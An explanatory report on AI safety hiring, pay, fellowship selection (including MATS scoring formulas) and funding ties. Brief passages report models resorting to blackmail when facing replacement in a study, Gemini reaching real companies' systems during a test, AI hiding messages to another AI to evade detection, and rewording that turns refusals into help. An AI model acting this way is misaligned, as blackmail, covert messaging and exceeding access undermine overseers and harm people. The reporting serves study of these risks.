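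Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* designs evaluations, reviews how people use the company's models and responds quickly to dangerous requests. Anthropic looks for a doctorate in chemistry or a related field, at least five years' work on defence against chemical weapons or explosives, and some knowledge of dirty bombs, which use explosives to scatter radioactive material. The formal minimum is only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and the company encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement.

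A typical case might begin when software flags a conversation about a toxic compound. The customer could be a student, a pest-control company, a novelist or someone trying to make a weapon, and all four might ask the same first question. The specialist reads the conversation and decides whether the later questions make sense for an innocent purpose. If they don't, the company can close the account or take the matter further. The specialist then works with engineers to change the software so that it catches similar cases and flags fewer innocent customers. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026) describes a job with more of this daily enforcement, at the same advertised salary as the policy manager's.

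By July, Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). Some concerned nuclear weapons and others financial scams, so only part of this hiring is aimed at preventing catastrophe. In a similar job focused on cyber-attacks, OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* designs safeguards against attackers and then tests whether they hold.

### Security of models and company systems

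A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, could run it without the company's safeguards. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* gives examples of theft, from reading signals that leak from a chip to an employee copying files to a personal account. A security engineer might start by listing every person and machine with access to the weights, then try to steal the weights, close any route that worked and try again.

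Engineers also have to protect the company from its own AI. An AI agent may have access to more internal systems than any single employee, and it can act faster than people can intervene. The frontier developers, the British institute and Redwood Research, a Berkeley non-profit, all work on this problem. A related job at OpenAI, *Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents* (2026), deals with AI programs that write and run code.

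AI companies are increasingly worried about spies. The Swedish article *AI-jättarna slåss om oväntad kompetens*, from Dagens PS, describes an OpenAI vacancy for a senior security investigator. The company values counter-espionage experience and requires an American security clearance or eligibility for one. Anthropic wants an engineer who can find listening devices and unauthorised radio transmitters in its data centres. Revelio Labs, an employment data firm, puts Anthropic's recruits to counter-intelligence work at 9 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026.

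### Policy work

Policy specialists work for governments, legislators and think tanks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) describes fellows who will work on biosecurity, the supply of trained people and how to evaluate frontier models for government use. Someone working on evaluation might find out what government departments test for now, ask engineers which further tests are practical, draft a rule, and revise it after lawyers and officials object.

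Government experience is useful even if it has nothing to do with AI, according to 80,000 Hours, because policy people can learn about the technology later. People who understand both computer security and the law are much rarer. Government pay is a disadvantage. The standard US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, which is less than the minimum for Anthropic's chemical weapons post. Axios reported that talented people were flocking to companies instead of government, but gave no figures.

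### Incident investigation

A Ukrainian article, Главком's *Компанії різко збільшили попит на фахівців із безпеки ШІ*, reports that Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test. The test environment had an internet connection by mistake, and the fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real one.

Someone investigating an AI incident would use the logs to reconstruct what the model did, find out which outside systems it reached and why it could reach them, and recommend changes. The work requires ordinary computer forensics and skill in reading records of a model's reasoning. AI companies investigate their own incidents and sometimes bring in an outsider, as OpenAI did with METR after the Hugging Face attack.

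Demand for "AI forensic analysts" rose by 169% in a year, according to LinkedIn. Главком describes them as people who analyse incidents and model behaviour, while Segye Ilbo says they extract digital evidence, which could mean ordinary detective work with AI tools. LinkedIn's percentage comes without a number of jobs, so demand could have risen from a very low level.

### Operations, research management and communication

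The least technical jobs are the easiest to enter from another career. 80,000 Hours says experience in marketing, event planning and community work carries over directly. The woman who wrote its advice used to write and edit mostly about religion and medieval history, and her manager once worked with a former critical care nurse on an AI-related project.

Management jobs can affect whether a company sells a dangerous model. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* runs the company's safety review, gathering concerns from researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff before a release and tracking each one until someone has dealt with it. OpenAI's *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems* explains the results to outsiders, including what remains uncertain. This job is in the marketing department, which may make it harder to publish bad news.

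### What the jobs pay

| Job | Employer | Advertised pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Head of Preparedness | OpenAI | $555,000 |
| Alignment engineer or scientist | Anthropic, in Segye Ilbo | $350,000–500,000 |
| Loss-of-control researcher | OpenAI | $295,000–445,000 |
| Biological and chemical risks researcher | OpenAI, in Axios | $295,000–445,000 |
| Cybersecurity risks researcher | OpenAI | $295,000–445,000 |
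| Threat modeller | OpenAI | $325,000 |
| Security preparedness lead | OpenAI | $293,000–405,000 |
| Senior security investigator | OpenAI, in Dagens PS | $230,400–500,000 |
| Chemical weapons policy manager | Anthropic | $245,000–285,000 |
| Biosafety red-teaming specialist | OpenAI | $158,400–320,000 |

Engineers seem to earn more than the subject experts they work with. OpenAI offers up to $445,000 to the researcher who builds biological tests and up to $320,000 to the biologist who helps decide what the tests should measure, plus shares for both. The comparison is rough because the two work in different teams and the biologist can work remotely.

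METR's salaries come close to the companies', but as a non-profit it has no shares to offer. Its notice for a *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) lists a range of about $286,000 to $503,000. Another, for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, lists $250,000 to $450,000, though METR may pay exceptional researchers much more. Operations staff earn less. A 2024 notice for a *Technical Recruiter* at METR offered $150,000 to $200,000. 80,000 Hours estimates that academic researchers probably earn less than those in companies and non-profits.

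### Which skills carry over from older fields

Cybersecurity skills carry over best. People who can attack a network, protect secret data or work out what an enemy will try next can do the same for an AI company. 80,000 Hours argues that a security professional can learn enough about AI more easily than an AI specialist can learn security, and that most of these jobs require little or no knowledge of AI at the start. But the company's own software may now be the intruder, and tools designed to detect dishonest employees may miss an AI that hides messages to another AI in ordinary-looking text.

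Biologists and chemists bring a sense of which steps in making a weapon are difficult. They are also used to handling dangerous information and telling legitimate research from a cover story. They have to learn that a language model can answer the same question well once and poorly the next time, and that a small change of wording can turn a refusal into help. A biologist learns very little about what the model can do from one nonsensical answer. Specialists also have to turn their judgement into rules that software can apply to a huge number of conversations, which few laboratory jobs require.

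AI companies want people who understand radiological weapons, and Anthropic counts work at the International Atomic Energy Agency or a national laboratory in a candidate's favour. Nuclear inspectors' skills could also help enforce a future treaty on AI. 80,000 Hours describes computer chips that prove their location to a registry and packaging that reveals tampering, which resemble the inventories and seals that inspectors use for nuclear material. Unlike uranium, however, a model's weights can be stolen by copying, so an inspector who finds everything in place can't rule out theft.

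### Which jobs employers cannot fill

Employers complain most about a lack of experienced people. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but could not find enough staff. She would like a team many times its current size of 35, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview.

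80,000 Hours finds that the worst shortages in security are of people who work on infrastructure, hardware and the verification of agreements, and of people who know both security and modern machine learning well. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, says demand for people with intelligence experience exceeds supply.

New laws could make the shortage worse. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills to carry out the outside checks proposed in a Massachusetts bill. The bill would require an evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months.

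Vacancies that stay open for years are weaker evidence, because companies often leave a notice up permanently to collect applications. In August 2026, FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026) listed a safety-training research post at OpenAI that had been open for 3.2 years and an alignment post open for two, but it also listed a data engineering job open for 2.9 years.

Many people want to enter the field. The Federation of American Scientists had 3,700 applicants for its 2026 policy fellowship, and 80,000 Hours describes technical research jobs as hard to get, which it attributes to a shortage of managers, since each can supervise only a few beginners. Employers are therefore short of people who can work without much supervision, and training more beginners will not solve that problem quickly. Employers also set their own hiring standards. Barnes's complaint shows that METR cannot find enough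 people who meet its standard, but a less selective organisation might consider the same applicants good enough.

80,000 Hours recruits for the field it describes, which is a reason for some caution about its account of demand. In its podcast episode *It’s still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez asks listeners who could work on AI safety to make a plan within a week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She wants even people who work on other important problems to switch, because she believes 2027 could be the last year when most people can make a difference. She discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders and also funds some of the groups she recommends. She also warns that applicants may hear nothing back, and that many people give up once they see how much work the change takes.

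## How do people enter the field, and does the training work?

Employers are short of experienced people, and most newcomers try to gain experience through a series of short programmes. A typical newcomer takes an introductory course, studies further alone or in a student group, helps with a part-time research project, wins a paid fellowship of three to five months, and then applies for jobs. Charities and AI companies run most of these programmes.

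### From a first course to a fellowship

BlueDot Impact is the usual place to start. Its introductory courses are free, take five or six days and are easy to get into. 80,000 Hours uses BlueDot, which has a staff of seven, to show how much a small team can achieve. If the courses made each of the nearly 1,000 former students now in the field 10% more likely to enter it, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of almost 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and the total would be about 20 careers at 2% or about 500 at 50%.

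Students can also join a university group, such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team. People who want to do technical research often work through ARENA, a month-long programming course whose materials are free online. It teaches how language models work and how to examine their internals. Many research mentors assume applicants already know this material.

People often do their first research project through SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, participants work remotely for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months, so they can keep a job or continue a degree. They don't get paid. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026.

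Each SPAR mentor chooses their own participants, and competition varies widely between projects. In autumn 2025, one project drew 249 applications and another drew five. SPAR's *Advice for applying* urges people to apply for many projects. That autumn, 13% of people who applied for one or two got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied for three to five and 33% of those who applied for six to ten. However, each application seems less likely to succeed when people send more of them. If applications succeed or fail independently, these figures imply a success rate of roughly 9% per application for people who sent one or two, and 5% for people who sent six to ten.

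Real careers are less orderly than this route. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* analysed 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes and found that only 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand. The true share is probably higher, because people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

### What the fellowships offer

The best-paid fellowships are at the AI companies. Anthropic pays fellows $3,850 a week, or nearly $17,000 a month. OpenAI (2026) announced a stipend for its new Safety Fellowship without giving the amount, but Scholars World, a website that lists opportunities, puts it at the same $3,850 a week. Constellation pays $8,400 a month for its Astra Fellowship in Berkeley. The best-known independent programme, MATS, pays $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel.

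A company fellowship is partly a long job trial. Anthropic's researchers propose the projects, and the company says more than 35% of past fellows later joined it full time. OpenAI's fellows get no access to its internal systems, so they work more like outside researchers.

GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, runs three-month fellowships in London and Washington. On GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, fellows spend two weeks exploring the subject before they settle on a research question with a supervisor. After School Africa's *GovAI UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track (£12,000 Salary)* lists the London pay as £12,000. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* is for people who don't want to do traditional research, and some of its past projects came from the British AI Security Institute. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* pays $21,000 but accepts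 only people who already have the right to work in the United States.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Entry requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | 5 or 6 days | None | Open to beginners |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time | None | Skills that suit a mentor's project |
| MATS | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | $6,400 a month, plus living costs | Strong reasoning and research potential |
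| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Ability to carry out research; no doctorate or papers needed |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend | Research ability and references |
| GovAI | 3 months | £12,000 in London, $21,000 in Washington | Right to work in the US, for Washington |

Horizon and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also run policy fellowships. Horizon places people in Washington. The IAPS fellowship lasts three months and drew thousands of applications in one round.

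Full-time technical fellowships have modest formal requirements, but competition for them is strong. By one informal estimate, the typical person who gets one has already been the lead author of a paper at a top machine-learning conference or done something equivalent. Many fellows can therefore already do research but lack a mentor in AI safety and a reason for employers in the field to notice them.

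### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) began as a part-time project by Stanford students. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, though the 2025 figure includes people who started an application but never finished it. MATS accepted about 7% of those who completed every stage.

The fullest account of MATS's selection process is an analysis of five cohorts, MATS (2026). Its website names no publisher, but the analysis uses applicants' private records and recommends changes to the next round, so it almost certainly comes from inside MATS. Its figures for summer 2026 also roughly match MATS's public figures. Longterm Wiki's copy of the programme's page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS's public count of 2,368 applications is slightly higher than the analysis's count.

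MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* starts with 2,203 applicants. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short, which left 1,991. Language models then scored these applications against written criteria, and 804 people went on to the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 applicants. MATS offered places to 126 of them (5.7% of all applicants) and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

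The overview of the analysis says that about 600 people reached the last stage, not 804. It probably means applicants for experimental research, by far the largest group, of whom 638 got through. They were also the applicants for whom MATS used the following formula, as MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* explains:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

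MATS scores technical execution as a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). It also multiplies the research mark by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the chosen projects, 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area and 0.60 if it is distant.

Ana, an invented applicant, is a physicist who has published several papers and taught herself some machine learning. Out of 100, the language model gives her 80 for research, 50 for machine-learning engineering, 70 for software engineering, 90 for mathematics and 60 for soft skills. The model classes physics as a neighbouring area, so her research mark falls to 80 × 0.85 = 68. Her mark for technical execution combines the two engineering marks and mathematics: 0.50 × 50 + 0.30 × 70 + 0.20 × 90 = 64. Her final score combines research, technical execution and soft skills: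 0.50 × 68 + 0.35 × 64 + 0.15 × 60 = 65.4.

Ana would have scored 71.4 if the model had rated her physics directly relevant and 55.4 if it had rated it distant. That 16-point difference is larger than the 15-point difference between the worst and best possible marks for soft skills. A rating of how close one subject is to another can therefore decide whether a mentor sees her application.

Mentors then apply their own preferences. Interpretability researchers weigh mathematics and research experience heavily, while those who work on keeping AI systems under control care more about software engineering and soft skills. References from people at AI safety organisations help most, which favours applicants who already know someone in the field. Applicants whose text seemed AI-written did worse, although MATS had no clear policy on this and used AI to mark applications.

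### How well the selection works

The score predicts fairly well which applicants mentors will want. When one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they didn't are picked at random, the ranked applicant has the higher score 82% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That result is partly circular, because low scores kept some applicants from reaching the mentors. Among those who did reach them, the figure is 68%.

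It is much harder to predict who will do good research. MATS asks mentors to rate fellows on their knowledge of the subject, their research, their understanding of AI safety and their commitment to its aims. Information from the application explained 8% of the variation in these ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after that. The accompanying text says less than 25%, which is wrong for two of the three. These figures are probably too high, because the analysis covered only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort and, in the two later cohorts, used at least seven pieces of information about each person. In groups that small, seven predictors unrelated to the ratings would appear to explain more than 10% of the variation by chance.

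Applicants to MATS who scored high on CodeSignal, a commercial programming test, were much more likely to get in. But among those admitted, the scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. This happened in three cohorts, and the analysis recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

The evidence for dropping the CodeSignal test is weaker than it looks. Height has little to do with how well professional basketball players score, because the few short people who become professionals have some other exceptional ability. In the same way, MATS may have admitted weak programmers only when they were unusually good at something else. The test would then look useless among fellows even if it was good at keeping out people who couldn't program. MATS could find out whether the test works by admitting some promising applicants without looking at their scores.

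The ratings are also a crude measure of performance. A mentor who thinks highly of a fellow tends to give high marks for everything, so the four ratings mostly reflect one overall impression. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts.

These ratings don't settle a long-running argument about whether the quality of fellows has changed. Some prominent people in the field think it has fallen, and complain that many fellows cannot explain why AI might threaten human survival. MATS's leaders reply that fellows' technical ability has risen and that most mentors now want people who can run experiments. Stable ratings support neither a fall nor a rise, though mentors may be comparing each fellow with others in the same cohort, which would hide a change over time. The two sides also judge quality by different standards, so they would disagree about a fellow who runs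 excellent experiments but has never thought about catastrophe.

Luck matters for individuals. One applicant for the autumn 2026 cohort had no machine-learning experience, though he had written papers on mathematics and automated planning. Astra and OpenAI's own fellowship rejected him. Of the nine groups he applied to at MATS, only OpenAI's safety team accepted him.

### What happens to former fellows

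MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, and 78% of the 72 who replied worked in alignment. The response rate was 46%, and people who had left the field had less reason to reply, so the share among all alumni was probably lower. It could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents worked in alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

MATS analysed 106 of the 123 replies to an alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025. According to its summary, 50% to 80% or more of respondents in each cohort worked at AI safety organisations, but the range in its table is 83% to 100%. The summary also says alumni credited connections and a stronger CV more often than improved skills, but the table lists 32 mentions of improved skills, 30 of a stronger CV and 24 of professional connections.

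A bigger problem with the employment figures is that they probably reflect a mistake in sorting the answers. The table adds up to 101 of 106 respondents at AI safety organisations and 86 at frontier AI companies, so at least 81 would have to belong to both categories. Someone on Anthropic's safety team might reasonably count twice, but it is hard to believe that four-fifths of respondents worked at frontier companies. Also, 33 of the respondents came from the summer 2025 cohort and had barely finished the programme, so we can learn little from their answers about its lasting effect.

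MATS's own announcements give somewhat lower figures. Before the January 2026 application deadline, MATS reported that about 80% of its 446 alumni worked in AI safety or security. By September it had 631 alumni and reported 75% for those who had finished before 2026. The LinkedIn analysis also found about 80% across the nine fellowships, but its methods were hurried, and its compiler warned readers not to treat the results as conclusive. It found only 218 people from MATS, fewer than half of the alumni at the time. People who have left the field may well delete the fellowship from their profiles, and the analysis would miss those who do.

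Published work is easier to check than careers. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published something from their fellowship. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, which preserves an earlier notice, gave a figure of over 80% for one cohort. The overall figure may be lower because recent fellows have had less time to publish. One fellowship project tested 16 models as agents in imaginary companies, and some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. But fellows who could already publish before they arrived might have produced good papers elsewhere.

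None of these figures has a comparison group. MATS selects talented people who are very keen to work in AI safety and who would probably find jobs in the field without it. It is possible that 75% of alumni work in AI safety and that 65% would have done so anyway, in which case the programme changed the career of one fellow in ten.

### How to measure the effect of a fellowship

The obvious way to test whether the training works is a lottery among applicants of similar quality. In summer 2026, MATS could have given 63 of its 126 places to the mentors' favourite candidates and drawn lots for the other 63 among the remaining 126 candidates the mentors had ranked. Researchers would then have followed the lottery's winners and losers for about three years. Assessors who didn't know who had won would have checked what jobs both groups held and judged samples of their work.

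Such a study would need several rounds. If 60% of the losers and 75% of the winners ended up working in AI safety, researchers would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so it could recruit enough people in a year if every cohort were as large as the summer one.

Mentors might object to giving up some of their choice, but they would lose little. MATS concluded from its own analysis that fine distinctions among the best applicants are largely guesswork. Comparing people just above and just below the score that MATS requires for the last stage would be cheaper, but it would reveal almost nothing because mentors very rarely rank anyone who only just passes.

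Even a lottery would leave two problems. Many of the losers would go to other fellowships, so the study would compare MATS with the next best programme rather than with no training. A winner might also take a job that a loser would have got. This would count as a success for MATS, although the field would have gained nobody. The second problem gets worse as the number of trainees rises faster than the number of jobs.

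### More trainees than new posts

The field expects to train 2,000 research fellows and 300 others in 2026, far more people than it has new posts for. If it employs 2,000 to 3,000 people and is growing by 20% to 35% a year, it has added between about 330 and 780 posts in the past year. Programmes are therefore training three to seven people for each new post. The true ratio of trainees to openings is somewhat lower, because people who leave the field also create vacancies and some fellows (11.1% in the LinkedIn analysis) go on to another fellowship.

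These numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that at least three-quarters of fellows stay in the field. Three-quarters of 2,300 is about 1,700 people, more than double the highest estimate of new posts. Some will work in ordinary university departments and companies that are not included in headcounts, and others will take another temporary fellowship. But unless employers create jobs much faster, fellows who finish in 2026 will probably find it harder to get a job than earlier ones did.

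One explanation for the mismatch is a shortage of supervisors, though there is no general shortage of people volunteering to mentor. MATS accepted all its would-be mentors in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. It may consider most of them too inexperienced, or it may lack the money and office space to host more fellows. More money would quickly solve the hosting problem, but not the lack of experienced mentors.

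80,000 Hours argues that the field needs more people of almost every kind because the AI industry is growing even faster than the effort to make it safe. It acknowledges that some jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what employers want, and those few tend to receive several offers. An employer that loses its first choice often finds the second much weaker and may hire nobody. On this view, a programme that produces a few excellent people is worth running even if most of its graduates end up elsewhere.

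Both accounts can be true, but they lead to different advice about expanding the programmes. Expansion makes sense if many fellows become experts within a few years, but little sense if most spend those years applying for junior jobs. Nobody has followed enough fellows for long enough to know which is the case.

A related complaint is that the programmes teach the wrong things. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, an essay by a young applicant who had studied the matter for about 30 hours, counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for people who did not want to be researchers, and none of those accepted more than 2% of applicants. The essay also cites a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, a movement to do good as efficiently as possible that has supplied many of the field's recruits and donors. The leaders said they most needed people skilled in leadership,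 policy and dealing with the media. But the sample is small and comes from one movement, whose leaders may look for different skills than the companies that do much of the hiring.

The essay compares two candidates for a senior management job. One is a researcher who did MATS and later became a research manager. The other has a business degree and spent years managing people at a technology company. The essay argues that employers would wrongly prefer the researcher because MATS looks like proof of commitment.

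An experienced recruiter replied that he would also choose the researcher, but for a different reason. He could teach a researcher to manage people adequately but couldn't teach a manager enough technical understanding to decide which projects mattered. A former civil servant agreed, having once taught mathematics to non-technical staff who all dropped out. The recruiter also admitted that MATS helps candidates partly because employers recognize it. Of four good hires he could think of, he might have missed two or three if the person reading their CVs hadn't understood what made them stand out.

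This argument is much stronger for managing research than for running an office or talking to legislators. IAPS had thousands of applicants for its policy fellowship but only a few qualified applicants for a job helping to run it. Organisations are still reluctant to take on inexperienced operations staff, because a badly handled payroll or visa application can cause serious problems, while a poor research project mostly wastes a mentor's time.

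### What rejection costs

Applying to these programmes takes a lot of work. The man who got into OpenAI's group at MATS spent 35 to 40 hours on the process, and thought someone more efficient would need about 24, including six to prepare for an interview. If we leave out interview preparation and assume 18 hours each, the 678 people who reached the last stage in summer 2026 but got no offer would have spent about 12,000 hours in total, or roughly seven years of full-time work. This estimate is crude because it applies one person's experience of a later round to everyone. It also leaves out the 1,399 people who dropped out earlier, and the time the same people spent applying to other fellowships.

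Some of that work is useful practice, since applicants have to come up with research ideas. But repeated rejection can drive capable people away. The essay on the talent pipeline describes how a selective programme for school students led its writer to expect steady progress, but six months of applications then failed. People in the field call applicants like this "bycatch", after the unwanted fish in a trawler's net.

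Most rejection letters advise people to apply again, and nearly half of those in one informal collection recommended BlueDot, which is frustrating for people who have already taken its courses. A few organisations do more. Horizon invites the strongest applicants it rejects from one of its programmes to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and puts their names on lists for employers. MATS gave at least one person who reached its last stage detailed comments on their test, many of them AI-generated. SPAR tells applicants that mentors often have more good candidates than places, and that rejection isn't a judgement of their potential. MATS has found it difficult to predict performance, which suggests that this is often true.

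### The dispute over founders

*AI safety undervalues founders*, the 2025 essay that used MATS data, argued that the field gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who start and build organisations. Part of its case is that a shortage of jobs makes people who can create them more valuable. A good researcher fills one job, but the founder of a successful research group may create twenty and train the people who fill them.

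Fellowships have produced some founders without setting out to. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, runs Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. He believes Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS. His account is better evidence that MATS made a difference than a count of alumni in jobs, because he knows what he had planned beforehand. But it comes from a MATS advertisement, and MATS had no reason to quote founders who would have started their organisations anyway. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for founders and aspiring field-builders.

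Critics accept that the field needs leaders but doubt that large programmes are good at finding them, because the employers with the most money mainly want capable researchers and programmes shift towards selecting the people those employers want. One reply to the essay on the talent pipeline was that nobody really knows how to train people in leadership and strategy.

Founders can also do harm. Frontier developers pay well for tasks to train their models on, and a start-up that sells such tasks may make AI more capable without making it safer. In late 2025 a defender of MATS knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, while a critic offered to bet that many more would appear within two years. A founder who turns down that business needs other funding before hiring anyone, and the few incubators that help new AI safety organisations are also selective.

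## Who pays for the work, and can the people who do it act independently?

Founders who don't want to sell to AI companies usually ask Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) for money. It is by far the largest donor to AI safety, and it mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### Where the money comes from

The totals in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) show how quickly its grants have grown.

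| Year | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, the foundation committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. The field's headcount has grown much more slowly, so there is far more money per person than two years ago. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which fits METR's difficulty in finding staff.

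Money committed in one year may be spent over several. Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, will receive $68 million over three. The foundation's largest AI safety grant ever is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. With another $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into the field, the four grants total about $308 million. If they all count towards the 2026 total, four organisations will get nearly a third of it.

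The foundation also decides faster than it used to. It approved the mathematicians' grant 12 days after the first conversation, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This helps organisations that would otherwise wait months for an answer, but it also means that two people can decide whether a research group exists.

Nobody can confidently calculate Coefficient Giving's share of the field's money. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* puts Coefficient Giving's grants for "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million since January 2024, while the foundation's own totals for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million. The two figures cover different periods and categories. Some grants are also not public, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

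Other donors give much less. One fund listed in the *Bulletin* began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000. The grant to Resolution is 800 times that maximum. EA Funds is starting a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team and hopes to repeat the success of its animal welfare fund. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another long-standing donor.

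AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety. OpenAI advertises salaries of $295,000 to $445,000 for several research posts. If the 373 safety staff in Olson's estimate each earned a salary in that range, their salaries would total $110 million to $166 million a year. Shares and computing would add a great deal to that.

Governments pay for their own institutes and some outside research. Britain put £100 million into its taskforce in 2023, and in 2025 its institute started a £15 million fund for alignment research with several partners, including Anthropic. Some American university grants for AI safety have combined federal money with money from Open Philanthropy. Public money is not always separate from the donors and companies.

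Some evaluators also earn fees. Commercial security firms sell tests to developers. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free computing credits.

### Donors with ties to the companies

Several of the field's donors also helped build the companies the field is supposed to check. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and now works there. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic and later moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle.

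Evaluators have similar ties. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, once worked at OpenAI. Transformer reports that Christiano later became head of safety at the US government's AI institute, and that he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

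None of this shows that anyone has softened a judgement, and Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts of interest in good faith. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was damaging to OpenAI. Publishing an equally damaging report on Anthropic would be a harder test of independence for an organisation that depends on Coefficient Giving.

Funding for this work may become more closely tied to AI companies. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a possible wave of new donations but has not said where they would come from. One likely source is people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic's founders, for example, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If that money arrives, researchers who recommend slowing the industry down will increasingly depend on donors who benefit financially from its rapid growth.

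Companies probably bias the work towards understating the danger, and donors towards overstating it. A company loses money when its staff conclude that a model is too dangerous to sell, while a foundation that has committed a billion dollars to preventing a catastrophe would find it awkward to learn that the danger was small. People who move from a company to a non-profit therefore still face pressure, though of a different kind.

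### How a close network shapes beliefs

In the best-known academic study of these pressures, an ethnography titled *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how the field's social, intellectual and organisational habits keep it going. They argued that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, threats to human survival and longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority) had merged into a single epistemic community. They looked at four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

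Their introduction follows an imaginary computer science student who joins a university group and reads *Superintelligence*. The student finds forums where people debate how AI will shape the future, decides on a career in reducing the risks, and takes a job building language models, while reading safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. The student has met many people by then, but most have read the same books. People who found *Superintelligence* unconvincing have probably left, so those who stay agree with each other more than a random group of computer scientists would.

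Forecasts can make such agreement look like independent evidence. If fifty people have read the same essay, they will give similar estimates of the chance of a catastrophe even if the essay is wrong. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, did invite disagreement. It offered up to $1.5 million, an unusually generous sum, for arguments that would change its own estimates of the risk. But the fund chose the question and the judges, so a critic who thought the whole exercise misguided had little chance of winning.

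Money also drew in people who didn't share the beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that some professors used Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and saw the money as a grant like any other. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt later in 2022 and the fund dissolved, which showed the risk of depending on one rich donor.

Ahmed's most practical complaint is about disclosure. Researchers who take money from the tobacco industry have to say so, but she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Some organisations are now much more open about their funding. Transformer, for example, tells readers that Coefficient Giving is its main funder in the same article that criticises the field's dependence on a small circle of donors.

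The study is limited evidence of uniform thinking. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and leave out others, so they can't show that AI safety is more uniform than, for example, research on AI ethics. Ahmed also opposes the field's priorities. She told Hendrix that politicians should not give in to "manufactured urgency", and that instructions for making biological weapons have been online since the internet began. Evaluators, however, test for practical help, not for facts that anyone can look up.

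### The field's replies

The study got three comments on LessWrong, the forum where many alignment researchers publish. Two were about the length of its paragraphs, and nobody responded to its argument.

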